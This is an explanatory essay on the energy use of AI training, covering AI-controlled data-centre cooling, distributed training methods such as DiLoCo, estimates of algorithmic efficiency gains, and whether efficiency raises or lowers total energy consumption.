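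DeepMind began helping Google's data-centre team with cooling in 2016. The researchers trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict the site's future PUE. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could rule out unsafe settings. Staff carried out the system's recommendations by hand. Evans and Gao (2016) report in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that the system consistently cut cooling energy by 40% at the test site.

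The effect on the whole site was much smaller. Evans and Gao equate the 40% with a 15% reduction in the site's overhead. If the site's PUE had been 1.12, for example, this would have lowered it to about 1.10 and cut total energy use by 1.6%. The published evidence is limited to one typical day, with the recommendations switched on and off.

Staff found the recommendations too much work to carry out, so in 2018 Google let the system control the equipment directly. Every five minutes it reads the sensors, predicts the effect of possible actions and picks those that should use the least energy within safety limits. It discards actions whose effects it can't predict with confidence. A separate system at the data centre checks the instructions again, and staff can take over at any time.

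*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that an AI system's improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at the start to about 30% after nine months. In winter, for instance, the system learned to make the water colder than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. The gain was lower than the 40% from 2016 partly because Google restricted the system to a narrower range of settings for safety. The improvement is measured against the period before AI control, so other changes at the sites may have affected it.

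### The trials in commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) later tested a similar system more rigorously, though not in data centres. The team worked with Trane, which supplies building controls, and used the system to run a chiller plant at a university and another at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

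Their controller considers about 100,000 combinations of settings every five minutes. Several neural networks predict the energy use of each combination and whether it would break one of 24 limits, such as a maximum water temperature. The controller discards combinations that would probably break a limit and usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. If the networks' predictions for a combination differ, the controller treats it as riskier. Occasionally it tries a combination with uncertain predictions to collect new data. The researchers retrain the networks every day.

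For three months at each site, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between this controller and Trane's standard rules. They ignored the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The new controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept within the limits about as often as the standard rules. Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder, which let the chillers use less energy.

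These results are the most reliable of the three projects, but the savings are the smallest. The trials may understate the benefit for an average building, because engineers had improved Trane's rules before the comparison. However, the controller saved least in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment ran close to its limits and the controller had fewer choices. Savings could also be smaller at a site that trains models at full load all summer.

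Luo and colleagues describe their method as similar to the one in Google's data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the commercial trials as reinforcement learning but not the data-centre system, which may only predict the results of each action and choose the best. This classification does not affect the energy saved.

### How much better cooling can still save

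In 2025 the average PUE of Google's data centres was 1.09, the same as in 2024. This covers all of its large sites over a full year, including the hot months, although Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* explains that new sites enter the average only once they run stably. If cooling and power equipment used no energy at all, the saving would be:

1 − 1 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 8%

Eliminating only the energy used for cooling would save less than 8%, because that figure also includes electrical losses. The 2016 figures imply that cooling made up about three eighths of the overhead at that site. At the same proportion, cooling would account for about 3% of total energy at a PUE of 1.09. A 100-day run drawing 100 MW would save at most 20 GWh if all the overhead were eliminated, and about 7 GWh if only the cooling energy were.

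Google says its data centres use 83% less overhead energy than the industry average, which implies an average PUE of about 1.53. At that PUE, the same run would need about 337 GWh instead of 240. DeepMind's control system can account for only a small part of this difference, since it cut overhead by 15% at the 2016 test site. Other companies that train frontier models can save less than the full difference by copying Google, because their new sites are usually more efficient than average. Epoch AI, for example, assumed a PUE of 1.2 in its estimate of Grok 4's training.

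Google's data centres used 42 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026), so the overhead came to about 3.5 terawatt-hours, or 11 times the estimate for training Grok 4. Consumption had risen by 38.4% in a year. At that rate, about three months of growth would cancel out the saving from eliminating the overhead.

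## Training one model across distant data centres

A company that can't get enough power or chips at one site can spread a training run over several. This doesn't reduce the number of operations, and the chips waste energy whenever they wait for data from another site. Google trains Gemini this way with very fast connections, and Google DeepMind has developed a family of methods, called DiLoCo, that can work over slow ones.

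### How Google splits Gemini's training

For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google split each copy of the model across the chips of one pod and used data-parallel training between pods, so the data centres only had to exchange updates for averaging. It trained Gemini 2.5 in the same *synchronous* way, with all the pods in step. OpenAI also used several data centres for GPT-4.5, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), but neither company has published the distances between its sites.

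Google's sites may be close together. Epoch AI, in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025), guesses that Gemini 2.5 was trained on 2 to 20 pods in two to four neighbouring buildings, perhaps all on one campus in New Albany, Ohio. In May 2025, Nvidia tested a similar approach with a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

Synchronous training needs a fast connection because a correction for every parameter has to cross it at every step. At 16 bits per correction, two sites training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would each have to send:

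405 billion × 16 bits ≈ 6.5 × 10^12 bits per step

If a step takes 26 seconds, that is about 250 gigabits per second (Gbps). The connection has to be faster than this because the first corrections are ready only once the backward pass has begun. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated such a run in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* and found that it needs 324 Gbps to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. An ordinary business internet connection might offer 10 Gbps. If n sites pass data around a ring, each sends 2(n−1)/n times as much as it would with two sites, so each of eight sites needs 1.75 times the bandwidth.

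Google's network is fast enough for this. A company without such a network, or one that wants to use whatever chips are available in distant places, needs a method that exchanges less data.

### DiLoCo: exchanging results every few hundred steps

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, reduced the traffic by letting each group of chips train alone for long stretches. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training. The method repeats four steps:

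1. Every group starts with a copy of the same shared model.
2. Each group trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the text, without contacting the others. It uses AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models.
3. Each group calculates how far its parameters have moved from the shared model, and the groups average these changes.
4. A second, *outer* optimiser treats the average change as a gradient, the kind of correction an ordinary training step calculates, and uses it to update the shared model.

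With M groups, θ_old for the shared parameters and θ_m for those of group m after its H steps, the update is:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

The quantity v is the *momentum*, a running total of past changes in which older ones fade. The constant μ, typically 0.9, sets how slowly they fade, and η is the outer learning rate.

Suppose a parameter starts at 2.0 and two groups move it to 1.6 and 1.8. The average decrease is 0.3, so averaging the two models would give 1.7. If earlier rounds left the momentum at 0.5, its new value is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.75. With η = 0.4, the parameter moves by 0.4 × (0.3 + 0.9 × 0.75) = 0.39, to 1.61. It moves further than it would with plain averaging because the earlier rounds moved it in the same direction.

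Plain averaging (μ = 0, η = 1), which comes from research on training models across phones and other small devices, did worse than momentum in DeepMind's tests. The evidence for DiLoCo is mostly experimental, because the average change is generally not the gradient of any function.

In the main experiment, Douillard and colleagues took a 150-million-parameter model already trained for 24,000 steps and continued training it in several ways. They measured *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

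| Continued training | Compute | Time | Exchanges | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 1× | 1× | None | 16.23 |
| Data-parallel, with batches 8 times larger | 8× | 1× | Every step | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo with 8 groups | 8× | 1× | Every 500 steps | 15.02 |
| One group, with 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | None | 14.72 |

With the same compute, DiLoCo did better than data-parallel training and exchanged data 500 times less often. Using that compute to train for eight times as many consecutive steps gave the best result, but took eight times as long.

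The method also worked with long gaps between exchanges. Having the groups exchange results every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Giving each group different kinds of text made little difference by the end of training. But beyond a certain point, adding groups helped little. Going from 8 to 64 groups took eight times the compute and lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

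### Streaming DiLoCo: sending the model in pieces

In the original method, all the groups send their whole model at the same time and wait for the result. The connection is idle for hundreds of steps and then needs as much capacity as in data-parallel training. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) spreads this traffic out by dividing the model into fragments of three layers each and sending them in turn. With two fragments and H = 100, for example, the groups would exchange one at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250.

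The groups also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the merged version arrives one or more training steps later, each group blends it with its own newer version. Delays of up to 10 steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Finally, the groups send each change as a 4-bit number, with one bit for the sign and three for the exponent, and add up the changes at 32-bit precision.

For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens, these changes cut the data exchanged from 4,418 terabytes to 11. Exchanging data every 100 steps reduces the total by a factor of 100, and using shorter numbers reduces it by another factor of four. Data-parallel training and Streaming DiLoCo both reached a loss of 2.45. Over a 1 Gbps connection, a shorter run of 25 billion tokens would take 109 hours with data-parallel training and 53 minutes with Streaming DiLoCo. Either method would take 40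 minutes on an infinitely fast connection.

Larger models don't necessarily need a faster connection, because the computing time of each step grows faster than the amount of data sent. In simulations of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, 1–5 Gbps was enough to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, compared with 100–300 Gbps for data-parallel training.

The streaming version also avoids most of DiLoCo's extra memory use. Each group has to store the shared model and the outer momentum as well as its own model, which takes two thirds more memory than data-parallel training. If the accelerators hold only the fragment in use and the host computers store the rest, the accelerators need only about 2% more memory for a 100-billion-parameter model. The training experiments used models of at most 4 billion parameters, mostly with two groups.

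### The cost of using more groups

If DiLoCo produces a slightly worse model, the developer needs more compute to make up for it. Charles and colleagues at Google measured the difference in quality using models of up to 10 billion parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The groups exchanged results every 30 steps. The table gives the loss relative to data-parallel training, so a negative number means DiLoCo did better.

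| Parameters | 1 group | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

DiLoCo with one group saves no communication between sites. The group applies the outer optimiser to its own changes every 30 steps, which improves ordinary training slightly. A company with a single large site could use this too, so some of DiLoCo's advantage does not depend on training across distant sites.

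Up to 2.4 billion parameters, the penalty for using several groups shrank as models grew. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to these results for each number of groups:

L = A × N^α

L is the loss and N the number of parameters. For data-parallel training, A is 18.129 and α is −0.0953. For DiLoCo with four groups, the values are 19.762 and −0.0992. The two curves cross at about 4 billion parameters, above which DiLoCo with four groups should do better than data-parallel training. In the 10-billion-parameter test, it was still 0.3% worse. Charles and colleagues had predicted the settings for this test from smaller models instead of tuning them, which may explain part of the gap. With two groups, DiLoCo did better than data-parallel training, as the formula predicted.

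Making up a small difference in loss can take a lot of compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the model's size, so by the data-parallel formula the loss falls in proportion to compute^−0.048. By this rough calculation, making up a 0.3% difference would take about 6% more compute, and making up the 1.1% difference for eight groups would take about 25% more. The number of groups therefore matters for energy use.

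DiLoCo also tolerates larger batches than data-parallel training does. A developer can therefore use more chips at once and finish in fewer steps, even where the network is fast.

### Decoupled DiLoCo: letting groups run at their own pace

In both earlier versions, if one group fails or falls behind, the others eventually have to wait for it. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement.

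Each group becomes a *learner*, which trains continuously and never waits for the others. After every step it reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment of the model. A central program, the *syncer*, maintains the shared model. The syncer runs on ordinary processors, which are less likely to fail than accelerators. At each step it handles one of 24 fragments:

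1. It waits until a minimum number of learners, the *quorum*, have reported. This number is usually one.
2. If there is time, it waits a little longer for others. This is the *grace window*.
3. It collects the fragment from the learners that reported and merges their changes.
4. It applies the outer optimiser and sends the new fragment to all the learners, which replace their own version while they continue training.

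A merged fragment should be back with the learners within two training steps. The time available for the grace window is therefore:

slack = 2 × step time − time to reach the quorum − time to merge and send

If a step takes 1 second, the quorum takes 0.3 seconds, and merging and sending take 0.5 seconds, the slack is 1.2 seconds. The syncer uses only part of this slack as a grace window, to leave a safety margin.

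Learners that have done more training count for more when the syncer merges their changes:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

A learner that completed half as many steps as another, with the same batch size, gets half the weight. One that completed the same number of steps with batches half the size, perhaps because some of its chips had failed, gets a quarter of the weight.

Averaging the learners' changes directly also produces a change much shorter than any one of them, because they point in nearly perpendicular directions. For example, eight perpendicular changes of length 1 have an average of length 1/√8, or about 0.35. For most of the model, the syncer therefore averages the lengths and directions separately and then combines them. With 16 learners, this raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on text tests and from 28.2 to 33.6 on image tests.

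The grace window was important when the Decoupled DiLoCo team mixed two TPU generations in one run. The slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added random speed differences of another 10%.

| Rule for merging | Goodput | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all 8 learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for 1 learner | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for 1 learner, then a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

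Without the window, the syncer usually merged one learner's work at a time, which made the model much worse. A brief wait restored the quality without leaving any chips idle.

A learner that has been away for too long copies the current model from a healthy one. The healthy learner continues training during the transfer, and the returning one then applies the fragments it missed. Timing affects which learners contribute to each update, so two otherwise identical runs would produce different models. The syncer records every such event so that engineers can repeat a run exactly. Google's method of finding faulty chips depends on this repetition.

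### Testing the headline figures

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) announced a training method that needed 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbps for data-parallel training. The method achieved 88% goodput, compared with 27%, and scored 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4%.

The bandwidth figures come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained at eight sites, with the chips computing 95% of the time and each step taking one second. The 0.84 Gbps figure also depends on 4-bit compression. At 16 bits, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 Gbps, which is 60 times less than data-parallel training needs, rather than 236 times less. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, 4-bit compression raised the loss by only 0.09%, while 2-bit compression raised it by 32%. With five-second steps, the requirements fall to 0.17 Gbps for Decoupled DiLoCo and 40 Gbps for data-parallel training.

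The goodput comparison is less fair because the 27% is for data-parallel training that stops whenever a chip fails. The elastic method Google used for Gemini 2.5 continues with the remaining chips and would reach 58% under the same conditions. The table shows the simulated results for clusters of different sizes.

| Simulated chips | 150,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
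| Data-parallel, stops after a failure | 72% | 57% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Data-parallel, elastic | 88% | 80% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 96% | 94% | 88% | 80% |

The simulated failure rate is also high. The team assumed that each chip fails once a year, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. The team acknowledges that it chose the number of chips arbitrarily. Meta's job with about 32,000 GPUs had one interruption per GPU every nine and a half years. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 126,000 do in the simulation, and goodput would be roughly 88% with elastic training and roughly 98% with Decoupled DiLoCo.

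Meta's interruptions were about three times as frequent per GPU at the 100,000-GPU scale. At that rate, Decoupled DiLoCo would reach around 96% and the other method around 80%, a far smaller gap than 88% against 27%.

The benchmark scores are close to the averages for a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. With eight learners, the method was about as good as data-parallel training, despite the penalty that Charles and colleagues had found for eight groups. The results were slightly weaker in shorter runs. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 68.0 on text, compared with 67.8 for data-parallel training, and 55.3 on images, compared with 56.2. The difference can reverse with more training, as it did for a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, which beat the data-parallel version on both text and images.

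These were the largest quality comparisons, and none used a model with more than 9 billion parameters. Training the 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of the compute used in a frontier run. Results from other groups are also mixed. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* acknowledges that *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) found that a version of DiLoCo produced a worse model than data-parallel training, even before any fine-tuning.

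Google DeepMind also tested Decoupled DiLoCo over real distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States. Over connections of 2–5 Gbps, training ran about as fast as with all the learners in one data centre. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because the team had not reserved extra bandwidth for the conventional run, which a company would do for a large project. The experiment is good evidence that Decoupled DiLoCo works over ordinary connections, but it doesn't show that Gemini's training would speed up 20-fold.

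### What the method changes about energy use

DiLoCo mainly changes where and when the computation for a training run is done, and which chips can be used for it. The amount of computation stays at 6 × parameters × tokens.

Higher goodput saves less energy than time, because stalled machines draw less power than busy ones. Raising goodput from 58% to 88% would shorten a run by 34% but cut its energy use by only about 12%, based on the idle and busy power that Newkirk and colleagues measured for an H100 server. Raising it from 88% to 98%, which is the more realistic comparison, would cut energy use by under 3%.

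The method also lets developers use chips that are free for only part of the day. Decoupled DiLoCo tested this with four permanent learners and up to 12 temporary ones, keeping the total compute the same. With four temporary learners, which doubled the computing power while they were available, training took 25% less time. Data-parallel training took 2% more time with the same extra chips, because it had to stop and copy the model to them whenever they joined.

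In principle, a company could use this flexibility to train wherever electricity is cheap or clean at a given hour. It could also use older chips for longer, but they would need more energy to train the same model.

### Whether any frontier run uses DiLoCo

There is no public evidence that a company has trained a frontier model with DiLoCo. *Gemini 2.5* describes synchronous data-parallel training, and in June 2026 Jouppi and colleagues still used that model's training as their example of training across data centres. Douillard's announcement describes tight synchronisation as highly effective for today's best models and Decoupled DiLoCo as one of several approaches Google is exploring for future ones. *ScaleAcross* (2026), a study of networks between data centres, notes that large training systems are still typically designed for the fast connections within a single site.

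Large companies may be using the method without announcing it, since they publish little about their recent training runs. A volunteer network has used a variant of it to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet.

Frontier developers also have less need to save bandwidth than most, because they can afford to build fast connections.

### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI estimated what such connections would cost for a run far larger than any so far. Its hypothetical design draws 10 GW and uses ordinary synchronous training, without DiLoCo. It places data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. One plant in Maryland generates 2% of what it could in a year because it runs only when local demand peaks. A 4,800 km ring of optical fibre connects the sites.

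The power could run about 3.7 million Nvidia GPUs. At 30% utilisation, they could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the compute Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4. Epoch AI assumes a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens.

Whether training across distant data centres works depends on how long the sites take to exchange updates after each step. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size they hardly improve each update. Epoch AI puts this limit at about 1.1 billion tokens, which gives 1.8 million steps of just under five seconds each. To slow training by no more than 5%, each exchange has to take less than a quarter of a second.

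Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the ring through fibre. Sending 16 bits for each of the 72 trillion parameters takes another 190 milliseconds at 6 million Gbps. That bandwidth is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but the whole network would cost only about $410 million. That would add less than 0.2% to the cost of the buildings (about $90 billion) and the chips and servers (about $150 billion).

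Decoupled DiLoCo could need far less bandwidth, roughly 2,500 Gbps if its simulated requirement grows in proportion to the model's size, although nobody has tested the method on anything close to this scale. But burying the cable accounts for about $256 million of the network's cost, and that expense is much the same whatever the cable's capacity. For a company building its own network, tolerance of failures would therefore be a better reason to adopt DiLoCo than cheaper connections. Low bandwidth matters more to a company that wants to use existing cables or start quickly.

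Epoch AI still expects companies to build larger single sites first. Splitting a run across sites complicates the software and adds long-distance links that can fail. Companies also have to deal with different permits and regulations and find skilled workers in each place. A large single site can run any training method, including future ones that might need too much communication for a distributed network. The growing share of reinforcement learning, however, favors distributed training, because different sites can generate attempts at problems with little communication between them.

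Power is the main reason to split a training run across sites. Grid connections involve long waits, utilities hesitate to build for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt or need less electricity than planned, and even the highest-capacity American transmission lines carry only 6–7 GW over long distances. Epoch AI therefore expects runs above 10 GW to use several sites, each with a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts of power.

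Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that Microsoft, Google and others are building connected gigawatt-scale data centres that could train a model together. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, part of one such network, is too small by itself for even the smallest training run forecast for 2030.

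## Whether efficiency lowers total energy use

Google has improved nearly every factor in the energy formula, yet its electricity use grows every year. Efficiency gains reduce the energy needed to reach a fixed capability, such as a certain exam score, but total energy use also depends on what developers do with the savings.

### How fast the compute for a fixed capability falls

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* estimates that the compute needed for a given pre-training performance has shrunk about threefold a year. The leading chips have also become about 1.4 times as efficient each year, so the energy needed falls faster still:

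3 × 1.4 = 4.2

At that rate, a model as good as Llama 3.1 405B, which took an estimated 33 to 39 GWh to train, would need about 2 GWh two years later.

The chip trend comes from data sheets, but the threefold figure is much harder to establish. Researchers infer it from the training compute, release dates and test results of many models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways of doing this.

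The simpler way to estimate how fast compute requirements fall is to pick a level of capability and compare the compute that successive models used to reach it. If the first model took 10^24 FLOP and another took 3.7 × 10^22 three years later, the requirement fell 27-fold, or threefold a year. Few models sit close to any one level, so one outlier can change the result enormously. Some estimates made this way are 30,000-fold a year.

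*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) instead fitted a formula relating performance to compute and date across hundreds of models, and estimated an efficiency gain of 2.8-fold a year. The formula wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the rate up to nine times slower.

Published estimates of efficiency gains in pre-training range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. They also leave out most of the progress in reinforcement learning and other later stages, because developers publish too little about how much compute those stages use. Epoch AI's best guess for all of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true value is between twofold and 50-fold. As a check, it compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much newer OpenAI model that took about the same compute to train but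 does far better on exam questions. The comparison implies gains of twofold to fivefold a year.

### How few innovations account for most of the gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains in algorithmic efficiency to particular inventions. They express each improvement as a *compute-equivalent gain*, f(C). A new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C, so a gain of 4 means the new method needs a quarter of the compute. The gain can depend on C, a possibility most earlier estimates ignored.

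Researchers removed modern features from a small Transformer one at a time and found that most improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted that the modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. This table shows the gains extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend for notable models in 2023. The shares are calculated from the logarithms of the gains because the gains multiply.

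| Change | Gain | Share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else counted, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

By this estimate, Google's invention of the Transformer accounts for nearly three quarters of the progress up to 2023, and DeepMind's Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and training text accounts for about a sixth. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule until DeepMind corrected it, but nobody has checked this assumption model by model.

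The gains are much smaller for anyone with little compute. At 10^16 FLOP, total progress might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over a decade. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline model. Mixture-of-experts models trained with ever more compute seem to become 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but the measured rate is zero relative to ordinary Transformers because they are always about twice as efficient as those.

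All these figures are based on models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. A small error in the slope would change the figure of 352 a lot. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* found for the same period. Better training data could account for much of the difference, but Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Epoch AI suspects that data matters more than algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. A tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and their designs don't differ nearly enough to explain that.

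If the dependence on scale is real, it also affects total energy use. In the usual model, capability is the product of algorithm quality and training compute, so better algorithms can replace compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. Under that model, a developer with a better algorithm has a reason to build a larger cluster.

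### What happens to the price

Training compute is secret for most recent models, but prices are public. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) identifies the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

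Energy use may not have fallen as fast as this price. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of matching a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall reflects shrinking profit margins rather than lower electricity use.

How fast costs fall also depends on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold a year on a harder one.

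Zhu (2026) reaches a very different result in *The Price of Intelligence*, which analyzes about 21,000 listed prices for 3,208 models. The price per token of a given model fell by only about 10% a year, while quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because token use by reasoning models grew faster than token prices fell. Part of the disagreement may arise because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, whereas Zhu's index covers the market more broadly. Zhu's quality adjustment is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the estimated rate of price decline by two thirds.

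### The rebound argument

In early 2025, after DeepSeek had matched Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the compute, many commentators expected AI companies to buy fewer chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied with the *Jevons paradox*, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Applied to energy, the argument runs:

1. Greater efficiency makes a given AI capability cheaper.
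2. Demand grows by a larger factor than the price falls.
3. The price falls by at least as large a factor as the energy needed.
4. Total energy use therefore rises.

Suppose efficiency improves by a factor g and the price falls by the same factor. If demand has a constant price elasticity ε, people use g^ε times as much, and each use takes 1/g of the energy:

change in total energy = g^ε ÷ g = g^(ε−1)

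If efficiency triples, total energy use falls by 42% when the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and rises by 73% when it is 1.5. Some rebound happens in both cases, but total use grows only when the elasticity is above 1.

Benchmark prices suggest that capability is getting cheaper, but Zhu's figures for completed tasks are the best evidence against this. If the cost of a task stayed flat for several years while efficiency improved, cheaper capability could not explain the growth in use. But the flat cost may be a form of rebound, since developers have used cheaper tokens to let models reason for longer.

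**Demand may grow by more than the price falls.** Epoch AI notes that spending on AI compute rose by more than three orders of magnitude while training methods became far more efficient. It gives two reasons. Better methods raise the performance a developer can expect from a very large run, which makes such runs more worthwhile. They also make AI cheaper relative to human labour, so customers replace labour with AI. Spending has a lot of room to grow, since American wages make up about 60% of GDP and all computing hardware about 0.6%.

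Distillation mostly spreads existing capability to smaller models, whereas DeepSeek's architectural changes should also improve the largest ones. The Chinchilla rule saves more compute at larger scale, so it gave developers a strong motive to scale up.

The history of other technologies is mixed. Most studies of modern energy markets find that rebound cancels only part of the saving. More economical cars have not made people drive so much further that they burn more fuel. As computing got cheaper, spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American GDP in 2000, but its share then declined even though prices kept falling. Epoch AI suggests that the market had become saturated. The same could happen with AI if its abilities stalled at roughly the level of a good chatbot. A sustained fall in spending on compute while prices dropped would be strong evidence against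 the argument that efficiency raises total energy use, but there was no sign of such a fall in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, which means nearly twice as much power if the chips became 1.4 times as efficient.

Whether the price of computing falls as much as its energy use depends on the kind of efficiency. An algorithm that halves the operations in a training run also halves the chip time, which is most of the cost. Better cooling saves only electricity. At the prices in the study by Newkirk and colleagues, grid power in Houston comes to about 2% of an H100's rent, so halving it would make computing about 1% cheaper and hardly affect demand. Extra use should therefore offset little of the energy saved this way.

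The exception is a company that is short of power. In Vahdat's example of a site that gets 700 MW instead of 1 GW, any power saved on cooling can immediately run more chips. The site then uses as much electricity as before, whatever the elasticity of demand.

### Growth that would have happened anyway

Rising energy use alongside rising efficiency doesn't prove rebound. Demand for AI also grows because models can do new things, investors supply money and companies fear falling behind.

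A company's accounts can't show on their own whether efficiency lowered its total energy use. If a hypothetical company's energy use rises from 100 units to 137 in a year while its computing becomes 40% more efficient, doing the same work with the old equipment would have taken 192 units. Efficiency saved 55 units if the company would have done all that work anyway. But if expensive computing would have limited the company to 120 units, efficiency added 17.

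Google's claims about avoided emissions depend on what it assumes would have happened otherwise. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) says that efficient hardware, better software and clean energy together avoided over 58 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2025. According to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* (2026), Google calculates that its emissions would otherwise have been five times as large. Google compares its actual emissions with a scenario in which it took no action, and seems to assume that it would still have done the same amount of computing. But if inefficient chips had made some AI services too expensive to offer, those services would have produced no emissions.

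A better test would need an efficiency gain that reached some companies and not others, for reasons unrelated to demand. DeepSeek's methods appeared suddenly enough for such a test, but the company published them, so every competitor could use them and there was no comparison group.

### The 2022 forecast

In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson and colleagues from Google and Berkeley predicted that the total carbon footprint of training would level off and then fall before the end of the decade if the whole field adopted four practices: using efficient models, chips built for machine learning, efficient cloud data centres, and locations with clean electricity.

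The main example was a Transformer from 2017. By 2021, Google could train a model of the same quality with 83 times less energy and 747 times lower emissions. This is strong evidence that the energy needed to reach a fixed capability fell, but it provides little evidence about total energy use.

"The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink" based its claim about total energy use on machine learning's stable share of Google's energy. That share was 10–15% in one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021, when machine learning performed 70–80% of the company's floating-point operations. But Google's total consumption rose from 12.2 terawatt-hours in 2019 to 15.4 in 2020, so if machine learning's share stayed constant, its energy use also rose by about 26%.

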